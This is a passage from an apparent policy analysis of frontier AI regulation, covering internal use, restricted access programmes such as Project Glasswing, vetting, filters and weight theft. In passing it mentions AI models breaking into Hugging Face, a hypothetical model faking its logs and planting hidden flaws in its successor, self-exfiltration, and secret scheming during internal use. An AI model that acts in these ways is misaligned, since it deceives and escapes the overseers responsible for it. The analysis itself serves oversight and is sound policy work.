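In August, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal closely fits the Hugging Face attack and might miss an incident that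 takes a different form.

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. California has also passed laws setting standards for independent AI audits and assessments (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

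A governor's order can't change a statute's definition of deployment or of a critical safety incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published that same month, still listed better information about serious incidents among California's needs. The report defends SB 53's basic design, which lets companies choose their safety practices and gives officials evidence to check them, because AI changes too quickly for anyone to write detailed rules with confidence.

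### New York, Illinois and the vetoed bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators first passed a stricter version, which would have banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill if they amended it, and the amended act follows SB 53 closely. It uses the same concept of deployment and imposes the same duties for internal use, including confidential summaries.

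New York's RAISE Act differs from California's SB 53 mostly in how quickly and how much developers have to report. Under RAISE, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and their frameworks must be more detailed. Kwon and Casper note that large developers must also register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew the registration every two years. California has no such register. But RAISE has no whistleblower protections like SB 53's, and it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

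Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws, which all combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Arnold and Llerena say all three define a critical safety incident identically, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would raise the same doubts under each.

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. If there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties, the developer could not have released it commercially or publicly, or used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation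 or legal compliance.

Larch's developer would therefore have had to pass that test before letting its own engineers use Larch to write ordinary code. SB 53 requires the company to assess and manage the risk as it has promised, but contains no general ban on using a model that is too dangerous.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has a good case on reporting. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, as long as this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. He has a weaker case on the ban on risky use, because OpenAI was running an evaluation, and the state would have had to argue that the insecure sandbox made that evaluation unreasonable.

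In his veto message, quoted by KQED, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give people "a false sense of security". Eight members of Congress from California had called the risks hypothetical. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the attack that they didn't regret opposing the bill, and Khanna argued for federal regulation instead. Such risks are no longer hypothetical after the attack, but that doesn't settle whether "unreasonable risk" is clear enough for a company to know, before it trains a model, what it will be allowed to do.

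### How the EU AI Act treats internal use

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Developers must document their models and meet the copyright duties described earlier. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

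Placing a model on the market triggers the developer's obligations. The term means much the same as it does under the product liability directive, and both selling access and publishing the weights can count.

The Act has a second trigger, putting into service, which applies to AI *systems*. A system is a trained model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window or a connection to the company's code. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use in the Union, to someone else or "for own use". As under the directive, a coding assistant that a company sets up for its own engineers in Dublin seems to qualify.

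It is disputed whether the heavier duties for *models* then apply. Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper, following an analysis by the researcher Matteo Pistillo, rely on Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Since engineers can do little with a bare model, nearly all serious internal use involves a system. On this reading, most frontier models used internally in the EU are covered.

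There are good arguments against that reading. Recitals help judges interpret a law but can't create duties that its articles don't contain. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. And according to Recital 97, the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties, if people's rights aren't affected.

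That last condition may support Kwon and Casper's argument more than it weakens it. If engineers use a model to write code for a product the company sells, or to build the next model, that use is hardly incidental. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models support this view. Their examples of "placing on the market" include using a model in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and nobody has tested the point.

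Two research exclusions also matter. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study how to detect misbehavior would qualify. Kwon and Casper argue that a model used to speed up commercial development wouldn't, because the company is working on products. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. It covers a developer that is still experimenting, but doesn't clearly cover one whose engineers have relied on the model every day for six months.

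The Act probably covers a frontier model that a company's European staff use routinely to build products for sale, and probably doesn't cover one that is still in testing. The system also has to be for use in the Union, so if Larch's developer has engineers only in California, it can probably use Larch internally for years without triggering the model duties. The same work at an office in Dublin might trigger them in the first week. The Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025, known as the digital omnibus, mainly concerned the timetable for high-risk systems and didn't propose to settle whether the Act covers internal use.

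### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it has to show compliance in other ways. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission warns such companies to expect more requests for information.

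Once the Act covers a model, the Code requires signatories to assess and reduce its risks over its "entire model lifecycle", so a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe has to start before release. It also has to protect the model against non-state outside attackers and insider threats, which include the model copying itself out. Signatories should bring in independent evaluators for each new model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days with the model before release. The two evaluators that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 got much less time than that.

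But signatories give the Commission the most informative document, a detailed report on a model that includes its test results and abilities, only when they place the model on the market. Kwon and Casper note that for a model kept inside the company, regulators mainly get the safety framework, a high-level description of the company's procedures.

The Code's incident rules are better suited to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must later explain the root cause. A break-in at another company fits "serious cybersecurity breach" without any need to show deception. Whether the duty covers the research model in that attack depends on the same dispute about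 internal use. The duty is easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if OpenAI had already made it available in Europe.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The United States has no federal frontier AI statute in force. If Congress passes one that overrides state law, it overrides SB 53 wherever the two conflict. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of the largest models to give the department their code, training data and weights on request.

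Kwon and Casper point out a mismatch between the bill's definitions of a covered developer and of deployment. A covered developer is anyone developing an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, which could include a company that uses one only for its own research. But the bill defines deploying as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". It would ban companies from deploying if they haven't taken part in the programme. A company that never deploys has little reason to fear that ban, although it could still have a duty to cooperate. The department could ask for the weights only if it knew that the company had such a model.

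The table compares the main duties at each access level. It assumes a large developer whose model is above every threshold.

| Law | Internal use | Research access, for evaluation only | Partner access | Public hosted access or open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, confidential summaries, incident reports | Same as internal use | Adds a public transparency report | New report only if the model has changed substantially |
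| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California, plus registration and faster incident reports | Same as internal use | Adds a public transparency report | As in California |
| California SB 1047, vetoed | Safety protocol before training; no unreasonably risky use beyond training and evaluation | Reasonable evaluation allowed | No release at unreasonable risk | No release at unreasonable risk |
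| EU AI Act | Disputed | Probably none before launch | Full duties for models, if a partner is in the EU | Full duties for models, if available in the EU |
| Risk Evaluation Act, proposed | Code, data and weights on request | Ban on non-compliant deployment may apply | Ban on non-compliant deployment | Ban on non-compliant deployment |

### Three gaps and the trouble with closing them

Kwon and Casper compared SB 53, RAISE, the EU rules and the Risk Evaluation Act as they stood in January 2026. They found three weaknesses in how all four deal with internal use: unclear scope, assessment at fixed points, and regulators who know far less than the companies.

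The scope is unclear because the same work can be both research and ordinary use. When Larch helps to write the code for its own successor, its developer can call that an experiment, even though the company may depend on the work. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria target the risk well, but regulators would have to rely on the company for the facts. A numerical limit, for instance on the total computing power a company spends running the model, would be easier to check and harder to evade, but it would cover some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones. A limit might still be the better place to start, since a company could dispute the meaning of "extensively" more easily than a number.

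Fixed assessments go out of date because a company can change an internal model every day, with no customers waiting for a stable version. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more, even though no single change was big enough to trigger a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The EU's Code handles this better in principle because it requires developers to update their assessments when a model's abilities change materially or it gets new tools, though the developer still judges what is material.

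Lawmakers could list specific triggers for a new assessment, such as skilled deception in a test or a connection to critical systems. But developers might train a model to pass the test, and officials would have to keep revising the list. Requiring developers to record changes continuously and allow inspectors to visit would make small changes harder to hide. It would also cost more and require inspectors who understand the records, and they can earn much more at the companies they would inspect.

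The imbalance in information is the hardest to repair, because a regulator often needs information to know whether it has the power to ask for any. Whether a law applies depends on a model's training compute and capabilities, which only the developer knows if the model is unreleased. Officials will learn from New York's register which companies to ask, but not what models those companies are running. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies also hand over the data behind their summaries. The government would then need secure systems and expert staff to hold some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets. It is also unclear whether confidential reports are enough. The secrecy problem looks as if it could be solved, since nuclear regulators in the United States have inspectors on site and drug companies submit their trial plans before they test a drug on people.

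Penalties don't solve the problem either, because officials can fine only the violations they find. A fine of $1 million is also trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Kwon and Casper list fines scaled to revenue, limits on outside sales, and personal liability for executives who lie about internal models. All of these depend on somebody noticing a violation, and when no outsider can use the model, that person will usually be an employee.

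SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen add that any employee in California is protected when reporting a breach of the law. An ordinary engineer who sees Larch faking its logs can therefore safely report the company if it has broken its own framework. If the framework doesn't forbid what the company is doing, the engineer may have no protection for warning the state.

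## How far access limits reduce risk in practice

Most of the laws described so far require less of a developer while few people can use its model. That is easier to justify if limiting access makes people safer. Limits can keep a model from people who would misuse it and give everyone else time to prepare. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted from its announcement on 7 April 2026.

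### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

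According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. These projects repaired flaws much more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

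Later counts are hard to reconcile. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's total for its partners. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, gives an outside tally based partly on Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) has a newer figure for repairs.

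| Measure | Figure | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Verified flaws that partners found, April to July | At least 129,000 | Anthropic's survey of some partners, in The Hacker News |
| Possible flaws in open-source projects, to 2 November | 37,966 | Anthropic's ledger, in VulnCheck |
| Open-source flaws listed as fixed, to 2 November | 217 | Anthropic's ledger, in VulnCheck |
| Open-source flaws with a confirmed patch, late November | 629 | Anthropic, in EconoTimes |
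| Published flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers have exploited | 2 of 442 | VulnCheck's own tracking |

The largest figure is the hardest for outsiders to check, and it counts discoveries, which don't improve security until someone fixes the flaws. The figure of 217 is probably too low, because VulnCheck itself found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish a flaw around the time they fix it. But even 629 fixes is only about one in eight of the 5,087 open-source flaws Anthropic had identified by late November.

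The quality of the findings is also in dispute. By May, outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated as serious, and 90.6% were real flaws. But Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities. By then Anthropic had begun asking maintainers to check findings themselves, because its own reviewers couldn't keep up. Results from one project don't outweigh a sample of 1,752, but they do show that unchecked reports create extra work for maintainers.

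VulnCheck takes the low number of exploited flaws as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws before attackers found them, so it doesn't show much about whether the danger was exaggerated. Nobody has measured how many attacks the restriction prevented, and there is no obvious way to do so.

Defenders may have needed other things more than access to the best model. By Anthropic's count, companies patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, which any business could buy. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. In October, Anthropic (2026) said that its partners had found many flaws but conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

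### Vetting

Vetting means checking who people are, and sometimes why they want a model, before letting them use it. It keeps out strangers and makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban. But it covers the organisation that applied better than it does everyone who can reach the model through that organisation or through the developer's suppliers.

On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, a small group from a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group also used leaked information about the company's practices. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published the story about two weeks later. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos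 AI model*, Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems.

The group used a hosted model and, as far as anyone has reported, never had the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. But the restriction failed on the first day, even though this was one of the most closely restricted models in the world.

Vetting also can't reveal what an approved person will do later. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, was an authorised scientist in a government laboratory.

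### OpenAI's programmes for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified cybersecurity defenders get the same model with looser filters, which still block requests to steal passwords or break into other people's systems. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for jobs such as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems. OpenAI said the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in being more permissive, and that it didn't expect the new model to do better on every hacking test.

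Members using the most permissive models must also protect their accounts against phishing, or show that their employer does. This is a sensible addition to vetting, since a thief with an approved user's login doesn't have to pass any checks.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. Applicants must show that their research fits their institutional mission and name someone to watch for insider threats. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) listed Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute among the first customers for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's separate model for the life sciences. OpenAI also sponsors access for trusted developers who are building defences against biological threats.

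It seems reasonable to restrict access more tightly for biology than for software security. Many good security researchers work alone, and a programmer who learns of a serious software flaw can often patch it in a couple of weeks. Nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that fast. The drawback is that a capable biologist without an institution cannot get access.

### Contracts

The biology programme's contract gives a customer 24 hours to tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend the customer without a refund. If someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms and OpenAI has to pay a third party as a result, the customer must reimburse OpenAI, unless the customer is a government body that can't legally agree to do so.

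Terms that require customers to report misuse and reimburse OpenAI influence organisations with something to lose. They will probably lead a drug company to train its staff and monitor the use of its accounts more carefully. But a customer can report only the misuse it notices, and an intruder has not agreed to the terms. The promise to reimburse OpenAI determines who pays after the harm is done, and it is worth little if the customer is a small laboratory with no money.

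### Filters

A filter blocks dangerous requests or answers, whoever the user is. Anthropic has published unusually clear figures on how much its filters do at each access level. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers for approved security teams. The company tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks, and The Hacker News gives the results:

- For a user outside the programme, the filters blocked every task at the first prompt.
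- In the tier for defensive work, they blocked 46.
- In the tier for authorised attacks, they blocked none. The model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards at all.

On this test, the filters stopped the public completely but did nothing to restrain an approved red team (people a company asks to attack it). At that level of access, safety depends on Anthropic choosing the right people and noticing if one of them misbehaves.

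Anthropic made these measurements itself, on its own product. It is also easier for a filter to block a plain request than to stop someone who is trying hard to get around it, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable in June.

Stronger filters also block more legitimate work. Anthropic says its public models refuse most cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects. Vetting programmes exist partly to let legitimate users do this work.

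### Logs and withdrawal of access

Logs let a developer spot suspicious patterns and work out afterwards who did what. They are useful only if a person or another model examines them and can tell a defender from an attacker. Telling them apart is difficult in security work because both may ask the same question about the same flaw. The Discord group used Mythos Preview for about two weeks, so if the logs showed anything odd, nobody acted on it in time.

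A developer can withdraw a hosted model within a day of deciding to act, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June. Withdrawal stops future use, but a customer who has already obtained working attack code keeps it. A full shutdown also hurts people who depend on the service, which gives a developer a reason to hesitate.

Developers cannot withdraw access to a model's weights once they have released them openly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the danger spreads in stages. Removing a large model's safeguards may take a professional team, but once the team posts its altered copy, people without that skill can download it.

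Developers have had limited success building safeguards that still work after a model's weights are published. One approach trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge, but according to Tse and colleagues, researchers have defeated the leading methods by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. They conclude that a developer who plans to publish the weights should set a lower limit on how capable a model can be in a dangerous area before it is too dangerous to release.

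Some of these contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, so they have little reason to overstate the problem. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights last. This gave the company a chance to find problems while it could still halt the release.

They also make a good case for openness. A hospital or government can run an open model on its own computers to look for flaws or investigate an attack, without needing a foreign company's permission. Customers who lost access to Fable for more than two weeks in June probably saw the appeal of a model they could run themselves.

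### Theft and distillation

Someone who steals a model's weights bypasses all of these limits, because the developer can't filter, log or cut off the thief's requests. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo and colleagues, identified 38 distinct kinds of attack that could lead to such a theft. According to the report, developers could not yet defend against the most capable states.

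A restricted model may leak without being stolen if its developer hands out copies. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

Through distillation, or training one model on another's answers, a rival can reproduce some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's account doesn't establish how much of the rivals' progress came from Claude's answers rather than their own research.

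Restricting access probably does more against distillation than against theft. A rival can't easily hide thousands of fake accounts among 200 partners, and it can't query a model used only inside the company. If the developer offers a filtered version to the public, a rival can still copy the model's general skills but will have more trouble collecting the answers the filter blocks. Restricting access may also make a model more attractive to thieves.

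### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction loses most of its value when someone else releases an equally capable model without it. The usual measure is how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The estimates vary a lot:

- In 2024 the research group Epoch AI put the lag at about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, as Özcan and colleagues note.
- In October 2025 Epoch estimated an average of about three months, using an index that combines many tests.
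- In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in the class of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse.

Epoch's figures measure general ability, and an open model may be closer to the frontier in programming than in virology. Anthropic's figure is a forecast by a company that benefits from seeming to be ahead, and it covers closed models as well as open ones. The period it named began this month. At least one rival was quicker, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face just over three months after Glasswing started. Restricting access to a model's hacking ability therefore seems likely to delay the spread of that ability by a few months to a year.

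Anthropic's own restriction was shorter than that. On 2 June it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5, to the public. The partners therefore had a model of this class to themselves for nine weeks before everyone else could use a filtered one.

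A nine-week head start is enough for a company to fix a lot of its own code, as Mozilla did. It is less useful for open-source software, where maintainers by convention get 90 days before a flaw is published, and users then have to install the patch. In the eight weeks before 2 November, Anthropic's ledger grew by 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. At that pace, even a year's head start would leave most of the flaws unfixed.

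### Who is left out

Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American government networks and infrastructure, was not included at the start. Tech Brew (2026) noted in its headline that the Discord group got Mythos Preview before CISA did.

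The chosen firms also gain a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security products, and their competitors did not have access to the model. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. A small bank without access could not get that help. Anthropic can reasonably reply that it started with software that huge numbers of people depend on. It estimated that an attack on most of the partners added in June could affect more than 100 million people. But a private company made that choice, and the firms it left out had no obvious way to appeal.

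Restricting access also means fewer people can check a developer's claims. The UK AI Security Institute did test Mythos Preview, and found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. That is independent evidence of the model's ability, but it provides little evidence about whether restricting the model helped. Most of the evidence on benefits comes from Anthropic and its partners. VulnCheck could examine only the 19% of open-source findings that Anthropic had made public.

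That secrecy is reasonable until users have installed a patch, because publishing the flaw earlier would help attackers. Anthropic has promised to give more detail after that. A subtler problem is that researchers with special access depend on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI's biology terms let it end access at its sole discretion, so a scientist who needs the model for the next project may hesitate to publish something embarrassing about it.

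Larch's developer would probably prevent more harm by choosing its 50 companies for how quickly they can repair their own software than for how much they pay. It would also have to consider the volunteer who maintains a small piece of free code that all 50 use, and who has no security team and no time to apply for access. If Larch never checks that code, or the volunteer can't keep up with its reports, any flaw in it remains at all 50 companies.

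## Whether safety duties should shrink with access

Restricting access protects people mainly from misuse by outsiders. It does much less to prevent harm by the developer's own staff or by the model itself. Whether a developer with few users should have lighter safety duties therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from outsiders and which duties exist only to address that danger.

### Three views

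On the exposure view, a developer owes more as its model reaches more people. Hardly anyone defends this as a general theory, but companies have often acted on something like it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic long advocated risk assessment requirements for commercially released models. In both approaches, the main duties begin at release rather than growing gradually as more people gain access.

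On the capability view, a developer has the same duties for a dangerous model no matter who can use it. Kwon and Casper argue that if a company must take certain security and safety measures to sell a model, it should have to take them to use a comparable model itself. Companies already know how to apply these measures, so lawmakers wouldn't have to invent a new kind of regulation. OpenAI's framework applies this approach once a model reaches the Critical threshold, where it requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans".

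Toh and Jain also start from capability, but they use it to decide who gets access to a model. They would sort models into three tiers and let fewer people use the more capable ones. A developer couldn't get a model into a laxer tier by calling it a teaching aid, because capability overrides the declared purpose. In their scheme, a developer must restrict access because its model is dangerous, so it would be odd to treat the restriction as a reason for owing less.

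On the substitution view, restricting access should change which duties a developer has. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, worry about two dangers of internal use. A model might secretly pursue goals its developer never intended while it helps to automate AI research, or a company might gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing. They recommend that companies:

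- test models for this kind of secret scheming before using them internally;
- decide which employees can use a model and for what, possibly with security clearances;
- set up a team to supervise internal use and a board to oversee the decisions;
- share safety information with cleared staff and government agencies;
- make emergency plans with governments.

None of these measures depends on having customers. Regulators of new chemicals, pesticides and dangerous pathogens already use similar ones, including limits on who inside an organisation may handle the material.

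Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) say in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* that an organisation should take responsibility for risks it is much better placed than others to understand or act on. When only the developer can use a model, nobody else can understand or act on its risks, so by this principle the developer's share of the responsibility is largest. They also list restricted access and staged release, alongside independent audits and adversarial testing, as controls for developers to combine.

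### A worked example

Suppose Larch's developer measures expected harm in millions of dollars a year. All the numbers here are invented, and the formula is:

expected harm = internal risk + (users × misuse rate × harm per misuse)

Internal risk is everything that can go wrong without an outside user, such as an escape during testing, sabotage by an employee or theft of the weights. Suppose it amounts to 20 units of harm. Larch has a million public users, one in 100,000 of them misuses it each year, and each misuse does 10 units of harm. The ten misuses therefore do 100 units of harm, which brings the total to 120.

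The company then restricts Larch to 1,000 vetted users, and vetting reduces the misuse rate to one in a million. The total falls by 83%, to 20.01.

| Arrangement | Internal risk | Harm from users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million public users | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| 1,000 users, not vetted | 20 | 0.1 | 20.1 |
| 1,000 vetted users | 20 | 0.01 | 20.01 |
| 1,000 vetted users, lighter duties for the developer | 40 | 0.01 | 40.01 |

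In the last row, regulators have relaxed the developer's duties because it has so few users, and internal risk has doubled. The total of 40.01 is still only a third of 120, but that is because of the restriction, and it would be 20 lower if the duties had not been relaxed. Relaxing them makes sense only if their burden was greater than 20, including whatever the public loses when safety work delays a useful model.

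In the same example, a filter that stops nine misuses out of ten prevents harm of 90 when Larch is public, but only 0.009 when it has 1,000 vetted users. Monitoring that halves internal risk prevents harm of 10 in both cases. With these numbers, the substitution view is right, and the company can drop the filter but should keep the monitoring.

Different estimates would support different views. If internal risk were 0.1, doubling it would hardly matter, and regulators could reasonably concentrate on models with many users. If it were 500, restricting Larch would reduce total risk by only 17%, from 600 to about 500. Lighter duties that doubled internal risk would then make the total higher than under a public release with full duties. The capability view is much more attractive in that case, at least for duties that reduce internal risk.

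Nobody knows the real inputs. Developers see only the misuse they catch, so they can't be sure of the misuse rate, and vetting may change it by much more or much less than a factor of ten. Internal risk is even harder to estimate, because there have been few serious incidents and the companies hold most of the evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that when a model's own goals go wrong, catastrophic harm is more likely to come from internal use than from outside use. This is one company's judgement, and it doesn't cover people who misuse a model deliberately, but it counts against treating internal risk as negligible.

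The harm per misuse may also rise when access narrows, since approved users often get a version with weaker filters. The 1,000 vetted users would do as much harm as the million public ones only if each misuse were 10,000 times worse, causing $100 billion in harm. Harm on that scale is far-fetched for most software flaws, but not for an engineered pandemic. Averages are also a poor guide, because an expected harm of 20 could mean a small accident every month or a tiny chance of a disaster.

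The formula leaves out Larch's effects on later models. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as upstream of release, because what a company does with its private models determines what it can later sell, and when. Suppose Larch writes a hidden flaw into its successor, which a million people then use. The harm would show up in the successor's figures, even though Larch introduced the flaw when it had no outside users.

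### Whether lighter duties reward caution

If a developer owes the same duties whether it has 50 users or 50 million, the law gives it no reason to restrict access. A company that has already paid for every safeguard may as well release its model widely and earn money from it. Lighter duties for restricted models would make restricting access cheaper, so more companies might do it.

Restricted access is a good reason to drop duties that protect against users a developer doesn't have, but a weaker reason to drop its other duties. A developer that restricts access already saves the cost of filters that work on millions of strangers and faces fewer product liability claims, so it doesn't also need an exemption from securing its weights.

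A company may also keep a model private for competitive reasons. If the model can do the work of scarce researchers, its owner may prefer to keep that advantage rather than sell it. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may cut back on outside access for this reason. A regulator usually can't tell whether a company is holding a model back out of caution or to get ahead, so a general reduction in safety duties for private models would apply in both cases.

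Liability gives a company some reason to be careful even if its other duties are light. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect them. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability isn't enough to ensure safety, which seems right, since the worst accidents could cost more than any company owns.

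### Whether they create a loophole

Kwon and Casper warn that companies will arrange their work to fall outside the rules. If the heavy duties apply only once a model has outside users, companies may keep their most capable models internal, where officials can see the least.

A company earns nothing directly from a model that nobody can buy. This limits the loophole, but less than it used to, because the company can sell a weaker or more heavily filtered version and keep the full one for itself. It can also sell what the private model designs, such as a drug, a film or a share portfolio, without giving buyers access to the model.

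Counting users can also badly understate how many people a model affects. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's plan for the model Grok to read every post and watch every video on X, more than 100 million a day, and match them to people's interests. A company could do the same with a model that only its own engineers can operate, and the model would still influence what everyone on the platform saw. Anyone who holds the exposure view should count these people too, in which case restricting logins doesn't justify much of a reduction in the developer's safety duties.

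The loophole argument is strongest for duties to test a model, secure it and tell officials about serious risks. It is weaker for rules about customers, because a company with no users has no one who needs a safety guide.

### Universities and small laboratories

The capability view could be expensive for people who pose little danger. A university group with a strong model and six doctoral students can't run a security department. Kwon and Casper accept that an overly narrow research exemption could discourage useful experiments.

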